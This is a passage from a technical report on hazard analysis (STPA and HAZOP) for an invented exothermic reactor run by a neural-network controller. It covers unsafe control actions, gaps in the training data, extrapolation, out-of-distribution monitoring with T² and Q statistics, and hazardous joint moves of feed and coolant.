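With continuous outputs, the same fault can also fit more than one type. Suppose the reactor passes 88 °C at 10:00 and keeps warming, and the network holds the feed at 90% until 10:05 before cutting it to 70%. A team could record this as a cut that came too late, a feed that was excessive for five minutes, or a 90% setting applied for too long. In a milder example from the handbook, a continuous "brake" command can stop too soon, but if the design has separate commands to start and stop braking, the same fault is a stop command that came too early.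 A team shouldn't spend long choosing a column for each row, as long as it has asked the question at the head of every column.

### What stands in for the process model?

In step four, the analyst identifies why the controller would act unsafely. STPA divides a controller into a process model, which holds its "beliefs" about the plant, and a control algorithm, which chooses an action given those beliefs. Thomas's example is the Mars Polar Lander. As the legs deployed during the descent, vibration produced a momentary touchdown signal. The computer's process model then indicated that the spacecraft was on the ground, so the computer shut down the engines, as specified. The lander fell to the surface even though no component had failed.

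According to Leveson and Thomas, a process model can go wrong because the controller receives false information, misreads or ignores correct information, does not get information in time, or has no source for it. They include conventional control in this scheme by treating the three terms of a PID controller as beliefs about how the process responds. Model predictive control fits even better because its process model is explicit.

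A neural network fits STPA's model of a controller badly because it turns measurements into setpoints in one calculation, $u = \pi(x)$, and no part of that calculation is labelled as an estimate of the plant. *STPA-RL* (2024) proposes treating the set of states in the learning problem as the process model and the policy as the control algorithm. This works as notation, but a list of state variables shows only what the network can distinguish, not what it has learned about how a reactor responds to more feed. Any such knowledge is spread over the weights, where a review team can't compare it with the plant.

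The team can still answer much of the question from outside the network, starting with the inputs. If coolant temperature is not among them, the network may receive identical inputs in January and August until the reactor begins to warm, and it will send the same setpoints in both cases. More training on the same inputs would not fix this. The team can then check the software that prepares the inputs. If it clips coolant temperature at 25 °C, the top of the training range, the network cannot distinguish 28 °C from 25 °C, even when the sensor is working.

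The training source is a learned controller's closest equivalent to a set of beliefs about the plant's dynamics. A network trained on a simulator with a clean jacket is, in effect, fitted to a plant that removes heat well, but the real plant will remove heat less well each month as deposits build up on its jacket. This matches a cause in the handbook, a control algorithm that becomes inadequate as the process changes.

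In the remaining case, the inputs and the training data were both adequate, but the network still learned a bad response. Someone has to run the network to find this, because no diagram will show it.

### RL-STPA and the drone

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) build a version of STPA around such runs. They keep the first step but drop the usual control structure, on the grounds that a policy trained end to end has no internal modules to draw. Instead, analysts divide the task into subtasks, which they can do by phases in time, by grouping states in which the network shows similar internal activity, or by asking experts where the natural breaks are. Training still covers the whole task at once, but evaluation is split by subtask, with test scenarios that start the trained agent inside one of them.

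Next, the analysts run perturbation tests, in which they disturb the sensors, actuators and surroundings over a grid of values and record where the agent fails. The sensor tests add random noise, block up to half the field of view and delay the readings by up to five frames. The actuator tests add noise and lag, and the environmental tests vary wind, fog and moving obstacles. From the failures, the analysts derive limits on where the agent may operate and changes to the reward and training programme, then start the cycle again.

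The demonstration uses a simulated quadrotor drone that delivers a package in a forest and must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. Senczyszyn and colleagues trained it for 20 million time steps and divided the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. They report results for obstacle avoidance, with 20 runs per condition.

| Wind | Success rate |
|---|---|
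| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

Replacing the single tree with a cluster of three, without wind, lowered the success rate to 90%.

The method found a weakness that a test in still air would have missed. Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the agent is safe to deploy in conditions close to its original training, including wind up to 4.5 m/s, but their results don't justify that conclusion. Even 20 successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 14% (at 95% confidence), and the drone failed once at 4.5 m/s. The test grid also includes no wind speeds between 4.5 and 9 m/s, the range in which performance collapses.

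In the still-air runs with one tree, the drone got past the tree every time, which was the criterion for success. But it still came closer than the minimum separation, which is the first hazard on the study's own list. The equivalent mistake at the reactor would be to count every run without a trip as safe, including those that spent an hour at 92 °C.

Magnitude errors are easy to misplace, as the table of unsafe control actions shows. It has one entry for each of the four types, and the entry under "stopped too soon, applied too long" is a failure to apply obstacle avoidance "with sufficient magnitude". In the handbook's scheme that belongs under "provided", and the paper's own methods section also treats magnitude as a separate kind of error. The misplacement matters because the paper attributes most of the failures in medium wind to this entry, and those included corrections that were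 too strong as well as too weak. The table also has no entry for the drone ceasing to avoid the tree before it has passed it, which is the kind of error that column is meant to cover.

Like "adjust mould level", the action in that table, "obstacle avoidance", is a name for a stretch of behaviour, not something the network outputs. Such names make the four types easy to apply, but they hide the actual numbers.

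Senczyszyn and colleagues state that the method cannot guarantee finding every loss scenario. Tests may miss rare cases, the simulator may differ from the real world, and the analysis finds correlations between conditions and failures rather than causes inside the network. They plan further training at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close, but leave the results to future work, so the study does not yet show whether the cycle of analysis and retraining makes the agent safer.

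The most useful idea for the reactor is to start the test inside the difficult subtask. A continuous process has few mission phases, but it has recognisable episodes, such as a load increase, a spell of warm coolant or recovery from a temperature rise. A year of normal running might contain only a few fast temperature rises. An engineer with a simulator can start a run at 88 °C with the temperature rising, let the network respond, and repeat the run with a late temperature reading or a sticking coolant valve.

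### Other STPA work on learned systems

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers. Road vehicles were the most common subject, followed by ships, drones and robots, and none of the papers studied a process plant. Only two modelled the system's development as well as its operation. Qi and colleagues see this as a gap, because a failure may originate in the data or the training. Their extension, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for the stages of development and for the layers inside the network. It also divides "provided" into "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete" and "perturbed", all of which appear among the HILLS guide words.

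Qi and colleagues apply DeepSTPA to a reinforcement-learning system for emergency braking, and the first unsafe control action they list is "incomplete reward function design". A missing reward term is worth finding, but it is an odd unsafe control action because it doesn't specify a vehicle state in which anything happens. Under the handbook, it would probably count as a cause. In the reactor analysis, a reward without a temperature penalty would explain several unsafe actions, so it fits better in step four. Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as comprehensive at finding hazards and ordinary STPA as partial, but they rate DeepSTPA as more time-consuming. These are the developers' own ratings, and the comparison doesn't include a count of the hazards that either method missed.

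*STPA-RL* uses a learning agent to search for loss scenarios in a system of platform screen doors, the barriers between a station platform and the track. This is quite different from RL-STPA, despite the similar name.

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, analyse an arrangement that a process engineer would find familiar. In a proposed flight test, a neural network flies one aircraft into formation with another, and a separate safety filter checks each command. The filter sends the aircraft the safe command closest to the one the network asked for:

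$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u} \lVert u_{\text{des}} - u \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad BC_i(x,u) \ge 0 \text{ for every } i.$$

Here $u_{\text{des}}$ is the network's command, and each $BC_i$ is a condition that keeps the aircraft's state $x$ within a safety limit. In the reactor, a filter that enforced the inequality for feed would reduce a command for 100% feed at 25 °C to 88%. The filter deals with magnitude directly, but only for limits that somebody has written into it.

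The filter is also a controller, so it has its own unsafe control actions. Hobbs and colleagues require it to correct commands that would break a limit, leave other commands alone, and hand over to the human pilot if it fails. By drawing and analysing the control structure, they also found that some feedback signals were missing and that someone must check the starting position before switching the network on. If the aircraft is already too close to a boundary, no filter can keep it inside. The same applies to a reactor that is at 89 °C and rising when an operator hands it over.

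### Eight unsafe control actions for the reactor

Neither the two process examples nor the studies of learned controllers cover a learned controller in a process plant, so the following entries were derived for the invented reactor. All of them lead to H-1.

| Type | Unsafe control action | HAZOP equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Network sends no new feed setpoint while the reactor is above 88 °C and rising | "No" |
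| Provided, excessive | Network sends a feed setpoint of 100% while the coolant is at 25 °C | "More", once the team adds the coolant temperature |
| Provided, insufficient | Network cuts feed by two points when a rise past 88 °C calls for ten | "Less", applied to the response to reactor temperature |
| Provided, wrong direction | Network raises feed while the reactor is above 88 °C and rising | "Reverse", once the team adds the temperature |
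| Too late | Network cuts feed five minutes after the reactor passes 88 °C, climbing one degree a minute | "Late", with a duration |
| Stopped too soon | Network ends a feed cut while the vessel still holds a lot of unreacted material | "Early", if restoring the feed counts as an action |
| Applied too long | Network keeps feed at 100% after the coolant has warmed past 17 °C | "No", applied to the response to coolant temperature |
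| Provided, by the operator | Operator switches the network on while the reactor is at 89 °C and rising | None, unless the handover is a node |

A HAZOP team could identify the first seven, although some would require the extra attributes from the previous section. The rows for excessive feed and feed applied too long describe the same unsafe region. In the excessive feed row, the network moves the setpoint into that region. In the other row, the network holds the setpoint constant while the coolant warms, so a reviewer looking only at setpoint changes would miss the problem.

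A HAZOP of the network's outputs would produce every row except the operator's. STPA adds that row because its control structure puts the operator above the network, which prompts the team to examine the operator's commands in the same way as the network's outputs.

For this reactor, STPA adds few deviations, and its main benefit is that each row includes a plant state. It is not known whether STPA would find more than HAZOP in a real plant. Thomas's tutorial lists seven comparisons that favoured STPA. In one, on a blood gas analyser, an existing failure analysis had found 75 accident causes and a student using STPA found 175. The earlier analyses in that list were mostly fault trees and failure mode studies, and none is identified as a HAZOP.

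STPA also requires the team to supply the context. The figure of 17 °C came from a heat balance, and 88 °C was a judgement about when a rise becomes urgent. If nobody on the team thinks of coolant at 28 °C, the table will have no row for it, however carefully they work through the four types.

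## What can go wrong at plant states missing from the training data?

To find cases such as coolant at 28 °C without waiting for somebody to think of them, a team can list the ways the plant might run, check which of them the training data cover, and look for deviations in the gaps. A plant state unlike those in the training data is called an out-of-distribution state. The network keeps sending setpoints as regularly as usual in such a state, but neither its training nor its tests have shown whether those setpoints are any good.

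### Which regimes the historian lacks

Engineers design continuous plants to run at steady state, so much of the data a historian stores is repetitive. Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues (2022), in *Data Quality Over Quantity*, repeat an older description of such records as "data-rich but information-poor". *Subspace Identification with Multiple Data Records* (2017) also warns that in a single very large record, the uninformative stretches swamp the informative ones.

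The table lists operating regimes that tend to be missing from a plant historian's data. The reasons given for start-up, shutdown and extreme weather draw on published sources, and the other reasons are inferences from how plants usually run.

| Regime | Why the records are thin or unusable |
|---|---|
| Start-up | Rare, and often run by hand |
| Shutdown | Analysts tend to cut it out of the data |
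| Trip | Lasts minutes, and the safety system makes the moves |
| Low load | Earns little, so operators avoid it |
| Rare feedstock | Arrives for a few days at a time |
| Degraded equipment | Develops over months, and repairs cut it short |
| Manual operation | Operators react to things nobody logs |
| Extreme weather | A few days a year, when cold may also block pressure sensors |

Start-up is the best documented of these states. AIChE's *Process Safety Beacon* (2005), a safety bulletin for plant workers, notes that some continuous plants start up so seldom that their staff have little experience of doing it. The US Chemical Safety Board's advice on restarting plants after a hurricane (CSB, 2017) says that many automatic systems run under manual control during start-up. Even a complete record of a start-up may therefore contain no example of automatic control.

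Accidents are also concentrated in these regimes. A CSB digest on start-ups and shutdowns repeats an estimate that incidents are five times more frequent during start-up than in normal operation, although the figure comes from loss data published in 1992. *The Hazards of Transient Operations* (Clarke, 2022) cites a 2016 insurance analysis in which failures of operation caused 57% of major losses. Of those losses, 63% happened while the plant was changing state. AIChE's count is much lower, with three of 38 major incidents (about 8%) during the start-up of continuous equipment. Even that share is disproportionate if a plant spends one week a year, or 2% of its time, starting up.

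Training data coverage varies between plants. A polymer plant that changes product every few days soon collects data on many transitions. *HOFLON* (2025) applies learning from historical data to start-ups and product changes.

### Records that exist but mislead

Many data historians don't keep every measurement. AVEVA describes a common method, swinging door compression, which discards points that can be approximated closely enough by a straight line between the points kept. Thornhill, Choudhury and Shah (2004), in *The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses*, tested the method on three uncompressed flow records from BP. When they kept one point in ten, the reconstructed signal lost some oscillations, its average shifted and its variance shrank. They recommend using data cautiously for this kind of analysis up to a compression factor of three (one point kept in three), and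 not using it above that. In one industrial data set, factors reached 93.8, and only five of the 21 measurements met that limit.

The limit of three is a rule of thumb. *Statistical Evaluation Data Exception and Compression Algorithm Applied Industrial Data* reports cutting the volume by 80%, a factor of five, with almost no error. Siang and colleagues add that many plants have switched compression off as storage has become cheaper, although the older years in their archives may still be compressed. Those years may contain the plant's only example of a rare event, such as a fast temperature rise.

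Data cleaning removes more plant states from the training data. Siang and colleagues advise discarding points outside the normal operating range. This is reasonable for their main example, models that estimate product quality, but for a controller it can remove the states that matter most. A common rule discards anything more than three standard deviations from the average. If the invented reactor's temperature averages 85 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C, the rule deletes every minute of data above 88 °C, where the team required the network to cut feed and add coolant. Siang and colleagues also warn that a crude filter meant to remove shutdowns can delete genuine upsets elsewhere in the record.

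Feedback control can cause a less visible problem by making cause and effect look reversed. Siang and colleagues retell an example from a distillation column, where returning more liquid to the top (the reflux) makes the product purer. In the plant's records, high reflux went with low purity, because the controller and the operators raised the reflux whenever purity fell. Someone who fitted a model to those records without knowing any distillation would conclude that reflux makes the product less pure.

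The reactor's records would have the same flaw. A conventional controller adds coolant when the reactor warms, so high coolant flow coincides with high temperature. If it controlled perfectly, the temperature would never move and coolant would seem to have no effect. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) gives a simple case in which the process's properties can be uniquely determined without feedback, but become mixed up with the controller's once the loop is closed.

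A learning method given the temperature before each move can partly separate the two effects, but not when operators acted on something outside the records, such as a phone call about a bad batch of feed. Deliberate test moves would help, but they bring their own hazards. A simulator avoids the historian's problems, though the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists the mismatch between simulated and real data as another source of error. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025) adds that detailed models of chemical processes are often too slow to generate enough training data.

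### What the network does beyond its data

A network with one input $x$ and one hidden layer computes

$$u(x) = b + \sum_j a_j\,\phi(w_j x + c_j),$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed curve called the activation function and training sets the other constants. The output is a sum of stretched and shifted copies of that curve. Inside the data, training adjusts the copies until their sum fits. Outside, the result depends on the tails of the curve, and there are two main cases.

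**Saturating units.** The function $\tanh$ levels off at −1 and 1. Far enough outside the data, every copy is flat, so their sum is constant and the network stops responding to $x$. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) proves that the output approaches this constant exponentially fast, even in networks with several layers.

**Piecewise linear units.** The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is $\phi(z) = \max(0, z)$. Each copy is zero on one side of its bend and a straight line on the other, so beyond the last bend the network is a straight line with slope equal to the sum of $a_j w_j$ over the active units. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that two-layer networks become linear along any direction from the origin, and finds in experiments that this happens almost immediately outside the training range.

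An engineer should still run the actual network. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) examined a network of GELU units, a smoother type that is flat on one side and nearly straight on the other. The measured network diverged on both sides, although one would expect it to level off on one.

*A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) compares ReLU and saturating networks on the settlement of soil under load. Three networks learned from the first two years of data and then predicted settlement up to year ten. All three fitted the training data to within about 3 mm. The ReLU network predicted 290 mm of settlement by year ten, which was 190 mm too much. The saturating networks levelled off too early, but because settlement does slow down, their typical error over the later years was 32 mm, against 104 mm for the ReLU network.

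Testing on held-out data from the same historian would not reveal errors in plant states missing from the training data. *Interpretable neural network system identification method for two families of second-order systems* (2025) points out that such errors need not come from overfitting, since nobody trained the network to be accurate in those states.

### The reactor at half load on a hot day

Suppose a heatwave warms the coolant to 30 °C while a fault downstream forces the reactor down to 50% load. Both values lie outside the training data, which stop at 60% load and 25 °C. The jacket has ample capacity, since at 30 °C it can handle about 81% load, but the network still has to choose the right coolant flow. If heat removal is proportional to flow, the fraction of full flow needed to hold 85 °C is

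$$f = \frac{L}{110} \times \frac{75}{85 - T_c},$$

where $L$ is the load in per cent and $T_c$ the coolant temperature. At the nearest corner of the training data, 60% load and 25 °C, the answer is 68%. At 50% and 30 °C it is 62%. Suppose the network has learned the corner correctly. What happens next depends on how it extrapolates.

| Behaviour beyond the corner | Coolant flow | Reactor settles near |
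|---|---|---|
| Flat in both inputs | 68% | 80 °C |
| Straight line, both slopes right | 62.5% | 84.5 °C |
| Straight line, no response to coolant temperature | 57% | 90 °C |
| Straight line, response to coolant temperature reversed | 51% | 97 °C, above the trip |

These temperatures assume that heat release depends on feed alone and that the network keeps coolant flow constant. In practice the network also takes reactor temperature as an input and would probably add coolant as the reactor warmed. But if the three-standard-deviation rule had removed everything above 88 °C from its training data, that correction would be an extrapolation too.

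The flat response can be hazardous even though the reactor runs cool. The reaction slows at 80 °C, so unreacted feed builds up in the vessel and can release its heat when the temperature recovers.

The reversed response could come from a coincidence in the records. If other units drew heavily on a shared coolant supply on the warmest days, the records would show low flow when the coolant was warm. A network could learn that relationship near 25 °C and extrapolate it to 30 °C.

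### An older argument about gains

Engineers met this problem decades ago in polymer plants that used neural networks as process models inside model predictive controllers. They were concerned about the process gain, the change in a measured variable per unit change in a manipulated variable once the plant has settled. The controller calculates its move roughly by dividing the desired change in the measured variable by the gain. If one extra point of coolant lowers the temperature by half a degree, a two-degree drop needs four more points. If the model predicts a drop of only a twentieth of a degree per point, the controller adds 40. If the model has the sign of the gain wrong, the controller removes four points, the reactor heats up, and the next move heats it further.

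Ordinary training does little to prevent this. According to a patent document from the European Patent Office, the usual algorithms minimise prediction error and take little or no account of the slope of the fitted function. A model can predict temperature well on average and still have the wrong slope in places.

Pavilion Technologies, a software company, dealt with this problem by limiting the network's gains. *Neural Network Based Model Predictive Control*, by Piche, Keeler and colleagues, describes a Pavilion controller on a Chevron polyethylene reactor in Texas, where some gains varied by a factor of ten or more. The paper cites Hartman (2000), *Training Feedforward Neural Networks with Gain Constraints*, for the training method that bounds the gains. Piche and colleagues trained the controller's steady-state network on two years of historical plant data covering every product the reactor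 made. Other practitioners had mostly ignored historical data, partly because it came from plants under feedback control. Piche and colleagues report that the variance of the main quality measure and the average time to change product both halved.

AspenTech, a competitor, attacked the whole approach. Turner and Guiver, in *The State Space Bounded Derivative Network*, gave ten reasons why neural networks should never control a plant. Among these, they argued that saturated units produce regions of zero gain, and that Hartman's method checks only a small sample of possible inputs. Their own network builds the limit into its formula. One of its curves is

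$$y = \log(\cosh x) + 1.1x, \qquad \frac{dy}{dx} = \tanh x + 1.1,$$

so the slope always lies between 0.1 and 2.1 and can never change sign. Outside the data the curve becomes a straight line. Pavilion had an answer as well: Martin, in *Designing Neural Network Gain Models That Extrapolate for NMPC*, combined a network with physical equations so that the equations governed extrapolation.

The technical objection was sound, although both companies were selling products and the successful Chevron installation is evidence against "never". Both sides ended up constraining what the network could do. *An Essential Evolution in Nonlinear Polymer Production Control*, which promotes AspenTech's network, explains that the objection mattered on these plants because product changes are their most dangerous procedure apart from start-up and shutdown.

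A learned policy maps measurements directly to setpoints without dividing by a gain, so a flat region will not produce an enormous move. The policy can still respond in the wrong direction. The team can test for that by extending its sweep of coolant temperatures past 25 °C and checking that the feed never goes up. A developer can also build the correct sign of the response into the policy, as Turner and Guiver did for their model, though the response may still be too small.

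### How large are the measured drops?

Few published measurements show how learned process controllers perform at plant states missing from their training data. The closest example is in *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning*, where a policy trained on a simulated reactor with a volume of 7.08 was transferred to one with a volume of 6.90, a difference of 2.5%. After further training on the new reactor, it did better than a policy trained from scratch, but this comparison doesn't show how much performance the original policy lost before retraining. The paper leaves multiple operating conditions to future work. The RL-STPA drone, whose success rate fell sharply in strong wind, is a clearer case from outside the process industries.

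There are better measurements for models than for policies. In *Obey validity limits of data-driven models*, Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020) trained networks on eight sets of points from a known function, then used an optimiser to search for each network's lowest output. They ran each search once with the optimiser free to go anywhere inside the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the data, and once with a classifier trained on the data to keep it close to actual points.

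| Shape of the data | Error, convex hull | Error, classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 8.52 | 0.11 |
| Two circles | 3.65 | 0.01 |
| Box | 2.14 | 0.07 |
| Box with a hole | 1.65 | 0.70 |
| Circle with a hole | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Two ovals | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Oval | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Second box | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In the banana case, the optimiser chose a point in the empty curve of the banana where the network predicted −5.2 but the true value was about 3.3. The error made the point look much better than it was. Gaps in the data do not always do damage, since three of the eight cases showed almost no difference. But a search for the best value tends to end up where the model's predictions are too favourable, and reinforcement learning also searches for the best value. If the reactor's policy was trained on a learned model of the plant, training may have steered it towards states where that model is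 wrong.

### Turning gaps into deviations

Clarke observes that many HAZOPs focus on steady operation, and recommends that the team list the transient operations, obtain the written procedure for each, and go through it step by step. For a learned controller, the team can use the same list as the rows of a regime table, then add how much of the training data covers each regime, what the network would do there, and who would notice if it did the wrong thing.

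The entries below were derived for the invented reactor.

| Regime | Training data | What the network would do | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up to 60% load | Three start-ups, all by hand | Nothing until handover; its first output is untested | Operator at handover |
| Restart after a trip | Four hours | Unknown; needs a simulator run from a warm, part-full vessel | Operator, if watching |
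| 50% load, normal coolant | None | Coolant flow may stay at its 60% value, so the reactor cools | Perhaps nobody, as there is no low-temperature alarm |
| 50% load, coolant at 30 °C | None | Sends 57% coolant flow where 62% is needed | Operator, if the temperature reaches the 90 °C alarm |
| 95% load, coolant at 23.5 °C | None, though each value is common | May keep a feed that the jacket cannot support | Operator at the 90 °C alarm |
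| Fouled jacket | Two months before the last cleaning | Sets coolant flow for a clean jacket | Operator, as the temperature creeps up |
| New feedstock | None | Treats it as the old one | Laboratory, at the next sample |

In the data column, the team should count separate episodes as well as hours, because two hundred hours of warm coolant from a single August cover only one set of circumstances. An engineer fills in the third column by running the network at the stated values instead of guessing, which would reveal the 57% figure.

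Each row then becomes an ordinary HAZOP entry, such as "less coolant flow than the heat load requires, at 50% load with coolant at 30 °C". The usual safeguards are to hand control back to the old controller in that regime, add an alarm, or obtain data and retrain. For the third row, a low-temperature alarm is probably the cheapest safeguard.

Written procedures do not cover everything a plant does. Clarke describes a 2013 explosion at the Williams plant in Geismar, Louisiana, where staff switched from one heat exchanger to a standby that had been idle for 16 months. Propane had leaked into the standby, and somebody had closed the valves between it and its pressure relief. The standby burst about three minutes after hot water entered it, and two people died. The plant had no written procedure for the switch, so a table built only from procedures would have had no row for it. The team can look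 for such operations by checking shift logs and alarm records, which Siang and colleagues recommend for finding abnormal conditions, and by asking operators what they do only a few times a year.

### Measuring the distance from the data

The pair in the fifth row, 95% load with coolant at 23.5 °C, would pass any check that looks at one variable at a time. Hotelling's $T^2$ takes account of how variables move together:

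$$T^2 = (x - \mu)^\top S^{-1} (x - \mu),$$

where $x$ is the current state, $\mu$ the average of the training data and $S$ their covariance matrix, which records how much each variable varies and which ones vary together.

Suppose the reactor's load averages 80% with a standard deviation of 10, and the coolant averages 17.5 °C with a standard deviation of 4. Operators have usually lowered the load in summer, so the correlation is −0.8. With each variable measured in standard deviations from its average, as $z_1$ and $z_2$, the formula becomes

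$$T^2 = \frac{z_1^2 + 1.6\,z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{0.36}.$$

On a normal winter day, with 95% load and coolant at 11.5 °C, $z_1 = 1.5$ and $z_2 = -1.5$, which gives $T^2 = 2.5$. At 95% load and 23.5 °C, $z_1$ and $z_2$ are both 1.5, and $T^2 = 22.5$. For roughly normal data, 99% of training points would have $T^2$ below 9.2, so the monitor flags the second state. The flag is correct because the jacket can support only about 90% load with coolant that warm.

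With dozens of measurements, engineers often use principal component analysis first. This finds the few directions in which the data vary most, and they compute $T^2$ along those directions only. The residual statistic, often called $Q$, covers what is left:

$$Q = \lVert (I - PP^\top) z \rVert^2,$$

where the columns of $P$ are the retained directions. If the reactor team keeps one direction, it will be the seasonal one, from high load with cold coolant to low load with warm coolant. The pair at 95% and 23.5 °C lies exactly across it. Its $T^2$ is then zero and its $Q$ is 4.5, well above a 99% limit of about 1.3. A team that monitored only the reduced $T^2$ would miss it.

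The half-load state, by contrast, barely exceeds the 99% limit on $T^2$. At 50% load and 30 °C, $z_1$ is −3 and $z_2$ about 3.1, but the full $T^2$ is only 10.5. That is less than half the value for the pair with both variables in range, because half load with warm coolant continues the seasonal pattern. $Q$ is almost zero. A plant may not keep the 99% limit for long, because with one reading a minute it would produce about 14 false alarms a day in normal operation. If the operators asked for a 99.9% limit instead, which is 13.8 for two variables, the monitor would accept half load at 30 °C as normal. Range checks for load below 60% and coolant above 25 °C would catch it, so the team needs them as well as the monitor.

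Neither statistic detects holes in the data. If the plant had run only near 65% or 95% load, $T^2$ would be lowest at the average, 80%, where there are no data. Schweidtmann and colleagues found several holes and a separate cluster in about 10,000 records from an Italian sulfur recovery unit. For such cases, they recommend a classifier that learns the outline of the data, although its settings are hard to choose automatically.

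Nonlinear relationships between variables can also cause problems. Li notes in *Machine Learning-aided Safety Hazard Detection and Identification* that principal component analysis suits linear relationships, but heat exchangers and many other units have nonlinear ones. Li compared it with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild data, on a standard simulated chemical plant. Both methods detected around 86% of faulty readings with under 1% false alarms. Li attributes the similar results to the simulator's nearly linear data and expects the autoencoder to do better on a real refinery.

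More sophisticated monitors can still miss a change in something that never varied during training because, as the National Academies explain, a learned detector represents only the differences its training required. In the reactor, an impurity in a new feedstock might change none of the logged measurements until the reaction speeds up. A coolant sensor stuck at 20 °C would give both the monitor and the network a false reading, and the monitor would miss the fault unless it also compared that reading with an independent measurement, such as the temperature at the cooling tower.

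## When are joint moves of several manipulated variables hazardous although each alone is acceptable?

A load of 95% and coolant at 23.5 °C are each common in the invented reactor's records, and only the combination causes trouble. The network's outputs can combine in the same way because it sets the feed and the coolant together every minute. Changes that would each be harmless alone can overheat the reactor when made at the same time.

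### The habit of taking one deviation at a time

A HAZOP team normally examines one deviation in one node at a time. The New South Wales Department of Planning confines the discussion of each guide word to the marked pipeline, the vessels at its ends and the equipment between them. The team reviews the drawing as a whole only after it has finished every line. BSI has HAZOP examine single deviations. For assessing several at once, it suggests fault tree analysis, which works back from an accident through the events that could combine to cause it. BSI also lists hazards that involve several parts of a system among HAZOP's limitations. Primatech recommends adding a "global node" for causes that affect more than one node.

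In the reactor, feed and coolant flow through different pipes, so they belong to different nodes. The team considers more feed with the coolant as designed, then less coolant with the feed as designed, and may never consider both deviations together.

Teams also have a rule for dismissing combinations, called double jeopardy. The consultancy Process Improvement Institute defines this as two independent causes existing at the same time, such as too much catalyst in a reactor whose agitator has also failed. It puts the chance of both arising at almost the same instant at about one in 10,000 per year. Safeguards that are adequate for each cause alone are very likely adequate for the rare combination, so the rule saves the team time.

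The rule depends on the causes being independent. Inspektor's *Przeoczone zagrozenie* (2025), an article in the bulletin of the Polish technical inspectorate, quotes the American petroleum standard API 521, which tests independence by whether process, mechanical or electrical links connect the causes. The article's example is a vessel designed for 1.0 MPa and fed from two sources, at 5 and 6 MPa. If each source has its own pressure regulator, the vessel receives both flows at full pressure only when both regulators fail together. With one failure per regulator every ten years and four hours to make each failure safe, the article gives a rate of nine times in a million years. If one controller drives both valves, a single failure opens both. At the same failure rate, that would happen once in ten years, about 11,000 times as often.

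When one network sets both feed and coolant, a single sensor fault can make it change both in ways that heat the reactor. Suppose the reactor's temperature sensor reads 80 °C when the true value is 85 °C. The reactor appears to have cooling to spare, so the network raises the feed and cuts the coolant. If an operator had set the feed and a separate loop had controlled the coolant, only the coolant would have changed.

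Inspektor also excludes latent failures from the rule, because an unnoticed fault can persist for months until something else goes wrong. A bad response in the network's weights is a latent fault. It is present from installation but has no effect until the plant reaches the state that triggers it.

Some review teams leave out scenarios that need several failures without checking whether those failures are independent. In a case study from the hydrogen-safety site H2Tools, a new coordinator found a team that had left out such scenarios for years without any auditor or inspector objecting. Primatech's *Multiple Failures in PHA* points out that failures with a shared cause can be as likely as single ones, and that their consequences can be worse. Better valves will not correct a bad control policy, just as more reliable level controllers will not help if a control engineer enters a wrong setpoint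 that upsets the controllers on two distillation columns.

### Two acceptable moves in the reactor

Suppose that, near 85 °C, 1% more feed eventually raises the temperature by 0.6 °C and 1% less coolant raises it by 0.5 °C. (The figure for feed matches the earlier heat balance with coolant at 25 °C, since 1% of a 60-degree difference is 0.6 degrees.) For a change in feed of $\Delta f$ per cent and in coolant of $\Delta c$ per cent, the temperature changes by

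$$\Delta T = 0.6\,\Delta f - 0.5\,\Delta c.$$

Software keeps each setpoint within 5% of its value at the start of every half-hour, which is long enough for the reactor to settle.

| Feed | Coolant | Reactor settles at |
|---|---|---|
| +5% | No change | 88.0 °C |
| No change | −5% | 87.5 °C |
| +5% | −5% | 90.5 °C, above the alarm |
| +5% | +5% | 85.5 °C |

Each move would pass a review on its own. As the last row shows, the team should not ban all joint moves, because extra coolant makes extra feed safer and a good controller will often raise both.

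These temperatures apply only if the network leaves its setpoints unchanged. A network working correctly would probably reverse the setpoint changes as the reactor warmed. But if the temperature sensor reads five degrees low, a true 90.5 °C appears as 85.5 °C, and the network is unlikely to correct the setpoints. The alarm will stay silent too if it uses the same sensor.

The sum can also be too low. It treats the two gains as constants, but in an exothermic reactor each further degree releases more heat than the last. A rough model shows how much this matters. Let $r$ be the final rise above 85 °C, and measure heat in units of what the jacket removes for each extra degree. Then

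$$r = h + 5.7\left(e^{0.07r} - 1\right).$$

Here $h$ is the heat imbalance that the moves create directly, 0.36 for each 1% of extra feed and 0.30 for each 1% of lost coolant. The other term is the extra heat that unreacted material releases as it warms. The 0.07 makes the reaction rate double every ten degrees, and the 5.7 is an assumption about how much unreacted material the vessel holds. For very small moves, the formula gives the same 0.6 and 0.5 °C as before.

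| Size of each move | Feed alone | Coolant alone | Both, by simple addition | Both, in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88.3 °C | 87.7 °C | 90.5 °C | 91.7 °C |
| 7% | 89.8 °C | 88.9 °C | 92.7 °C | No steady temperature |

At 7%, each move alone still keeps the temperature below the alarm. When the moves are combined, the reaction's heat grows faster than the jacket can remove it, so the temperature never settles and climbs until the trip at 95 °C. A team that added the moves' separate effects would have expected a stable 92.7 °C. A real reactor would eventually run short of unreacted material, and the model's constants are invented, so an engineer would need reaction data to find the real threshold.

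### Strong and weak directions

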